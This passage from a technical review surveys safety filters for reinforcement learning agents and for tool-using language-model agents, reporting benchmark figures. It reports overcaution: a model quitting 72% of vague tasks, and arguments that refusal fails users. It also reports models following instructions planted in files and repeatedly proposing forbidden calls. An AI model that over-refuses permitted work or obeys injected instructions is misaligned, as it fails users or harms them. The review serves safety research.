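Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless an engineer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimiser without a solution. Several unsafe proposals in a row could also shrink the set of safe actions to almost nothing, as happens to the ball at 1 metre. Their version of masking was limited too, because it required the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the box of all actions. For the ball at 0.4 metres, this would allow only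 pushes between −0.2 and 0.2 and exclude the push of −0.8 that returns it to the top.

### Masks that fit the safe actions better

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024) later removed this restriction. Its masking methods work with convex sets of permitted actions that need not be boxes. This matters for a quadrotor, where the safe thrust for one rotor depends on the thrust of the others.

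Their *ray mask* moves each action in a straight line towards the centre of the safe set. It multiplies the action's distance from the centre by the ratio of the distance to the safe set's boundary to the distance to the full set's boundary, both measured from the centre in the direction of the action. For the ball, the centre of the safe pushes is −0.4. The safe range extends 0.6 above it and the full range 1.4, so a push of 0.8 becomes −0.4 + 1.2 × 0.6/1.4, or about 0.11. Below the centre, the two ranges end at the same point, so a push of −0.5 stays as it is.

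The *generator mask* requires the permitted set to be a zonotope. The agent chooses the factors s, each between −1 and 1, and the mask adds up the generators weighted by these factors. For a single interval, this is the same as squeezing the range evenly.

Like masking a list of actions, the *distributional mask* sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. Drawing an action then requires a random walk inside the permitted set, which takes N³ steps for N action dimensions, or 64 for four. The exact learning signal would also include a term for how the total probability of the permitted set changes with the policy. Stolz and colleagues leave this term out because they cannot compute it efficiently for zonotopes.

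They tested the three masks with PPO on four simulated tasks and report that each mask led to higher final rewards and faster learning than PPO without a mask. In three of the tasks, the mask enforced safety. In the fourth, which involved a walking robot, it enforced a limit on the power supply, so masking can help even when the forbidden actions are not dangerous.

### Filters for agents that learn from derivatives

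Walter and colleagues studied projection and ray masking with SHAC, an algorithm that differentiates through the simulator, and compared it with PPO and SAC. They added a third task, in which the agent controls a household's battery and heat pump to reduce electricity costs while keeping the temperature and the battery's charge within limits. They placed the filters between the agent and the simulator and did not include them in PPO or SAC, so these two algorithms attributed the results to the actions they had proposed rather than the filtered ones.

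The table gives average returns over ten runs, leaving out runs that never learned a stable policy. Higher is better, so −8 is better than −596.

| Task | Algorithm | No filter | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
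| Quadrotor | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Household energy | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| Household energy | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |
| Household energy | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |

A filter can help one algorithm and harm another on the same task. In the household task, the ray mask reduced SHAC's losses by a factor of 13 and increased PPO's by a factor of more than 100.

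For SHAC on the quadrotor, Walter and colleagues blame the missing derivative, since the best actions there are mostly safe and the agent has no signal guiding it back to them. Their remedy is to add a term to the quantity that the agent minimises:

c × (executed action − proposed action)².

If the ball's agent proposes 0.8 and the filter executes 0.2, this term pulls the next proposal down towards 0.2. Once the proposal is safe, the two actions are equal and the term becomes zero. The term works like the benchmark's penalty but also gives the direction in which the agent should change its action. With it, projection performed about as well as training without a filter, though one pendulum run in ten still failed to learn, compared with two in ten without the term.

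The filters also slowed training. On the pendulum, training took four to five times as long with projection and seven to ten times as long with the ray mask. Walter and colleagues expect that specialised software could reduce this slowdown.

### Adding a filter after training

Adding a filter to an agent that has already learned its task keeps the agent safe, but the agent may no longer reach its goal. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) shows how this happens in experiments on grids of 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 cells.

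In one experiment, an agent learned a route to a goal, and new obstacles were then placed across the route. Without a filter, the agent hit an obstacle. With a filter that replaced every unsafe move with a stop, it halted in front of the obstacle and stayed there because its policy kept outputting the same unsafe move.

Jin and colleagues instead consider the rest of the route when choosing the replacement. Their method checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, it copies the agent's estimates of how good each action is in the nearby cells. It then simulates many moves with the filter in place and updates the copy, which lowers the estimates for moves that the filter would block. The agent acts on the updated copy, but the filter still checks the move before the agent makes it, so a mistake in the simulation can cause a detour but not a collision.

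With N = 0 the agent looped, but with N = 1 it reached the goal. Averaged over six starting cells, its route was 6.2% longer than the shortest one. With N = 2 the excess fell to 4.6%, but the computing time per step rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

In a second test, a gate on the agent's usual route stayed closed until the third step. Stopping in front of it happened to be the best response, so the simple filter did slightly better than the new method, whose route was 5.8% too long with N = 1. An agent that had retrained with the closed gate took a detour that made its route 35% too long. If the gate had stayed closed for seven steps or more, the detour would have been better than waiting.

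Looking ahead is harder when obstacles move. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid.

### Learning how strong the wind is

A filter may also restrict an agent because it allows for disturbances much stronger than the real ones. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) replaced a fixed worst-case bound on disturbances with one that a program updates during flight. They tested it on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, in an artificial canyon that narrowed along the route. Air from the rotors bounces off the walls, so the disturbances grow as the canyon narrows.

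After each step, the program subtracts a simple model's predicted motion from the measured motion and treats the difference as the disturbance. It uses recent states, actions and disturbances to predict the mean and standard deviation of the disturbances over the next few steps. The filter then accounts for every disturbance within three standard deviations of the mean. It accepts an action if every state that could follow is clear of obstacles and the drone could return from each one to where it is now. Otherwise a conventional controller takes over, and the agent skips that step of its training.

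Hadjiloizou and colleagues compared this with the same filter under a fixed worst-case bound. They report that the updated bounds let the agent train with fewer restrictions without making it less safe.

The looser filter has a weaker guarantee. Even if the disturbances follow a bell curve and the program estimates it perfectly, about three in every 1,000 steps will have a disturbance outside three standard deviations. Most of these would do no harm, but the worst-case proof no longer covers them. Hadjiloizou and colleagues also exclude sudden events, such as a person pushing the drone.

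The experiment provides little evidence about whether a less restricted agent finds better policies, because the drone's agent learns to imitate the conventional controller rather than improve on it. Its training reduces the difference between its actions and the controller's.

### Does restriction keep the agent from finding good policies?

An agent cannot learn the value of an action it never executes. Real filters reject some safe actions along with the unsafe ones, and the best safe policy may include one of them. A filter that accepted every safe action would rule out only policies that the designer does not want.

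Suppose the braking car starts at rest at distance 6 and should reach the wall as quickly as possible. With the exact safe action set, it can drive at speeds 1, 2, 2 and 1 and arrive in four steps. Under the squared-speed rule, it can never go faster than 1, because it would need to be at least 4 units from the wall after its first step at speed 2. It must also stop one unit short, however long it trains, because the rule forbids touching the wall while moving.

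The usual reply is that a filter also removes actions that are not worth trying, so the agent spends its time on better ones. In the benchmark, filtered agents performed better from the start and learned about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster. PPO's results on Walter and colleagues' two balancing tasks also support this reply. In those tasks, an agent that loses control of the pendulum or quadrotor is both unsafe and unsuccessful, so blocking unsafe actions also guides the agent strongly toward completing the task.

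A safety filter helps less when the algorithm already learns efficiently. Without a filter, SHAC came within 5% of its final return on the quadrotor after about 20,000 steps. It needed about 46,000 steps with projection and 67,000 with the ray mask, and ended with a worse policy in both cases. Krasowski and colleagues add that an agent may learn more about how a system behaves by trying unsafe actions, which is useful in a simulator but rarely acceptable on a real machine.

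In the household task, SAC filtered with the ray mask had the highest return, even though some of the actions with the highest reward are unsafe and filtering them out could lower the best achievable return. PPO with the same mask had the lowest return.

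## Software agents built on language models

A language model produces text, but a surrounding program can treat some of that text as instructions to other software, known as *tool calls*. An agent built this way receives a goal in ordinary language, makes a call, reads the result and chooses the next call, until its output marks the task as finished. It may search a folder, edit a file, send an email or pay a bill.

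Some tool calls are irreversible, and an early call can make a later accident possible. An engineer can therefore put a filter between the agent and its tools, as the Munich researchers put a check between the planner and the brakes. Most of the model for a car comes from physics, but for a software agent the engineer has to describe the state, define an unsafe set, model what each call does, and provide a fallback for when the filter blocks a call.

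### Describing the agent's world

The full state would include the transcript so far and everything the tools can reach. No program can tabulate that, so the engineer may reduce it to a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. The reduced state must keep everything that affects what later tool calls do. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may transfer only a limited amount to each recipient per day, so the state must include a running total of the day's transfers to each recipient.

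The unsafe set should describe outcomes rather than wording. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, point out that a command to delete an account contains no harmful text. The harm depends on whether the user authorized the agent to delete that account, which the command does not show.

Some rules don't define an unsafe set. Ray considers the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The agent never definitely breaks this rule, because the confirmation may still come. Ray proves that no filter acting before each call can enforce the rule without also blocking agents that would have complied. If the rule instead requires a confirmation within the next ten calls, and the first nine don't include one, the filter can refuse any tenth call that isn't a confirmation, but it can't make the agent send one.

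A reliable model of what tool calls do is hard to write. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes by how far someone can undo their effects. Their draft labels put 115 tools in the most irreversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, only 75 ratings matched the draft labels. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on what happens afterwards. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy undid the agent's edit but also erased changes that someone else had made since.

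*POLAR* (2026) uses hand-written assumptions about reversibility to block any call that can't be acceptably reversed. *SafeMCP* (2026) trains a model to predict the next state and hides tools that could lead from that state to irreversible harm. The agent can continue with the remaining tools. Either filter can allow a harmful call if its assumptions or predictions are wrong.

### A risk limit computed from logs

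*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a filter that limits the probability of harm during a task of fixed length. The engineer chooses the yes-or-no facts and lists the possible results of each action in each state. The probabilities come from logs of earlier tasks. The filter is a table of permitted actions for each state. It always permits HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person.

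Logs give only estimates, so the method surrounds each estimate with a margin of error. Suppose the logs contain n results of an action in a given state, and k different results are possible. The differences between the true probabilities and the recorded shares then add up to at most

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2)R/δ ) ).

Here R is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain results, and δ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small for at least one of them. With n = 4,000, k = 2, R = 100 and δ = 5%, β is about 0.064. Because the probabilities of the two results sum to 1, each can be wrong by up to half of β, or 3.2 percentage points. An action that never caused harm in 4,000 trials could therefore still cause it up to 3.2% of the time.

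The engineer must choose n for each pair before looking at the logs, so that the results can't influence the choice. If the logs contain fewer than n results for a pair, the method assumes that any result on the engineer's list could have any probability, including 100%.

The filter's risk then follows from a backward calculation. Let Vₖ(s) be an upper limit on the risk of reaching the unsafe set from state s within k more steps. It is always 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT. Elsewhere V₀ is 0, and

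Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of max over q of Σ q(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where q covers all the probabilities that the logs leave open, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Unlike the Hamilton-Jacobi formula, this calculation assumes that the agent always chooses the most dangerous permitted action. V is therefore an upper bound on the risk of every permitted continuation, rather than evidence that one acceptable continuation exists. The machine that accumulated a 56% risk over 20 separately approved steps would fail this test with a 5% limit.

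The limit holds for any controller that takes only permitted actions, even one that uses the whole transcript or tries to cause harm. An operator can replace the language model without recomputing the filter, as long as the tools respond the same way to the new model.

The program starts with a filter that permits every action. While the risk at the starting state exceeds the budget, it forbids one action in one state at a time, favouring removals that reduce the risk most and interfere least with the task. It always finds a filter that meets the budget, because forbidding everything except HALT reduces the risk to zero.

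This can rule out actions that are safe under the earlier definition. Suppose an agent gives itself write access too early, which makes a harmful write possible at the next step. The agent could still halt, so a safe continuation exists and gaining access is safe under that definition. But if the filter permits both the access and the write, one permitted continuation ends in harm, so the filter must forbid at least one of them.

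### Tests in a file-system sandbox

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with known probabilities, so they could compare the calculated limit with the true risk. They built filters from 200 separate sets of logs with a risk budget of 10%, and the true worst-case risk stayed within both the calculated limit and the budget every time. However, the filters were conservative. One had a calculated limit of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%, and it forbade about half of the state-action pairs.

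The second environment was a simulated file system, where an agent had to get confirmation and then make a change in a protected folder. Four facts described the state: whether the agent was in the folder, could write, had confirmation, and had already issued a destructive call. These facts give 16 possible states, and with six actions there are 96 state-action pairs. Two kinds of action sequence led to harm, but neither appeared in the logs, which came from 4,000 tasks run by a well-behaved scripted agent.

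The filter forbade 4.2% of the pairs, or about four. A simpler filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact forbade nothing, because it gave the unseen harms a probability of zero. Under the simpler filter, a controller that looked for ways to cause harm succeeded every time.

Baheri and Wei tested the same filter with seven controllers. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small open Qwen2.5 models, each run at two levels of randomness. Each controller attempted 150 tasks. In 39 of these, a file contained planted instructions to do something harmful. When the filter blocked a call, it prompted the model for another, and it halted the task after four blocked calls in a row. The table shows the scripted agent and the three models at zero randomness.

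| Controller | Harm, no filter | Harm, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered tasks ended in harm, so the average harm rate is below 0.29% with 95% confidence. The 3-billion-parameter model usually tried to change permissions too early. When the filter refused, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped, and so it succeeded more often. The smallest model kept proposing the forbidden call until the filter halted the task.

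These are small models in an environment that Baheri and Wei designed, and most real agents have many more tools and relevant facts. The filter should enforce the same limit on a more capable model, but only if the filter's assumptions about the environment are true.

The sandbox result also depends heavily on the engineer's list of possible results. The calculated risk was 0.00 only because the actions still available to the agent have no harmful results on the list. The 4,000 observations per pair could not establish a risk that low by themselves, since a harm that never appeared in them could still have a probability of about 3%. If the engineer leaves out a possible harm, the guarantee no longer holds. If an action has a harm on its list but never causes it in the logs, permitting the action at each of ten steps with a 5% budget would take roughly 160,000 observations, with the same R,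 k and δ as before.

The yes-or-no facts must also capture everything in the history that affects the next state. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether the results of an action also depended on the previous state. They found no dependence with all four facts, but when they removed the confirmation fact, the test detected a problem in four of seven pairs. They note that the test can show that a list of facts is inadequate but can't prove it adequate.

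A missing fact could also raise the risk limit. If the history can change the probabilities by a total of η, the limit over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. The largest difference measured in the sandbox was 0.08, which chance could easily explain. A real difference of that size could raise the limit by up to 40 percentage points over ten steps.

### Learning to recover from text

Many tasks can't be reduced to a few yes-or-no facts. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train a small language model, ReGuard, to judge safety from the text of an agent's observations and actions. The engineer supplies a measure of how far the world is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. For each proposed action, ReGuard estimates the lowest value this measure will reach if the agent then acts as safely as possible. If the estimate is zero or below, ReGuard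 helps the agent recover by replacing the action with the one that has the highest estimate.

In one experiment, a shopping assistant had to bring a cart within a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. Suppose a cart holds items costing $30, $20, $15, $10, $10 and $5, and the assistant has two removals left. It can remove the two most expensive items and leave $40. Removing the $5 item first brings the total closer to the budget, at $85, but leads to a doomed state, because even removing the $30 item next would leave $55.

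ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting carts. Three small models without the safety training met it from four or five, and GPT-4o, a much larger model, also met it from seven. Eight carts are too few to show a reliable difference.

Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard in a driving simulator, where an agent reads a description of the road and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. When ReGuard chose every action, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. The best of five general-purpose models, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%. A filter given the car's true position succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%.

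ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It rejected only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy would fail.

In the third setting, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The researchers gave it the correct manoeuvre, so the test was whether it could word the advice persuasively. When ReGuard gave advice only after predicting danger, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that responded only to urgent warnings, safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, but 57.1% of runs still failed.

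ReGuard has no formal guarantee because nobody has proved a bound on the error in its estimates. The text may also leave out something important about the world. Training requires a simulator that shows the real consequences of actions, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is still a problem for many agent tasks.

Similar difficulties arise when the unsafe outcome is social. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) use a second model to supervise conversations, including those in at-home autism therapy. They don't claim an absolute guarantee, because the system can't be certain of the state of a conversation and social norms are hard to turn into exact constraints.

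### Reachability inside the model

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies backward reachability to text generation. A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the list of numbers that represents the latest token at one of the model's internal layers. The unsafe set contains the states where a separate classifier rates the text so far as probably offensive.

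A small network then estimates V, the lowest safety score the text will reach if the model always picks its most likely next token. A negative V predicts offensive text if nobody intervenes. V reflects only the model's present policy, so a state with negative V may still have a safe continuation. Karnik and Bansal look for one by trying small random changes to the internal state and keeping the change that raises V most.

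For the model Llama2-7b, the network flagged 98.5% of the responses that turned out offensive and passed 75.0% of the others. Across the models tested, it gave warning an average of 7 to 10 tokens in advance. The researchers then steered five open models on prompts that otherwise produced offensive responses. The table compares how many responses became inoffensive under this method and under two earlier methods that also change a model's internal states.

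| Model | Karnik and Bansal | SAP | RE-Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 12% | 33% |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 19% | 48% |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 22% | 38% |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 30% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 40% | 40% |

The same classifier defined the unsafe set and scored the results, so the table doesn't show whether people would agree with its scores. The steered responses were also less closely related to the prompts than those from the other two methods. Karnik and Bansal note that offensive language is only one kind of harm.

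An operator could also use the warnings to halt the model or call in a person, but many would be false alarms. On one test set, about 14% of Llama2-7b's responses were offensive. At that rate, and with the detection rates above, about 60% of the warnings would be about harmless responses.

### Is stopping always safe?

Baheri and Wei assume that HALT leads to safety from every state outside the unsafe set. Ray similarly treats a blocked call as having no outside effect, which leaves out any harm from delay. Pandya and colleagues object that doing nothing can cause harm, as when a car heading for an obstacle at high speed crashes because an agent refuses to steer it.

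Stopping works well in some software tasks. When instructions are vague, for example, stopping to ask for clarification usually does little damage. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, but it quit 72% of the tasks. A language model simulated the tools and another graded the results, so the scores are only a rough guide to real harm.

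An agent that stops partway through a task can cause an accident, as tests on robots have shown. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robot controllers trained not to complete a forbidden task. When these controllers took over partway through the task, some left it unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding. Liu and colleagues instead trained a controller to keep the arm still and the grip unchanged. It completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of runs on average, with no recorded drops or other physical incidents. The researchers used this method only for tasks where they had first checked that holding still was safe.

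A monitor that can only stop an agent may look safer in tests than it is. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a monitor that ended the driving simulation when it expected a collision at the next step. The stopping monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because ending a simulation prevents the crash, whereas a real car would keep moving. Adding a recovery policy helped little because the monitor often gave its warning too late for the car to recover.

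Li and Zhao argue that refusal also fails the user who needs the task done. They suggest limiting what an action can affect, for example by giving the agent access to one folder instead of the whole account. The agent could then continue many tasks without making a dangerous call.

Disagreement about whether halting is a good fallback is mostly about which tasks the agent performs. Halting works well if the world stays in an acceptable state when the agent does nothing, that is, if the halted states form a control invariant set. This is often true when the agent is drafting a document, searching files or preparing an unsent payment. A moving car or a robot holding something heavy over a person needs a recovery policy instead.

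Software agents can need a safe way to stop. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scenario in which halting an agent puts desalination plants out of action for days, and people have no other source of water. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for operators to be able to stop an agent and, where necessary, reverse its effects.

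An engineer could adapt the risk-budget filter to such tasks by giving HALT its own probability of harm in each state. The backward calculation would still work, but forbidding every action except HALT would no longer guarantee zero risk. If halting halfway through the transfer of records had a 10% chance of losing data, no filter that relied on halting could meet a 5% budget from that point. The engineer would have to add a safer fallback, such as a tested way to restore the old database, or prevent the agent from starting the transfer.
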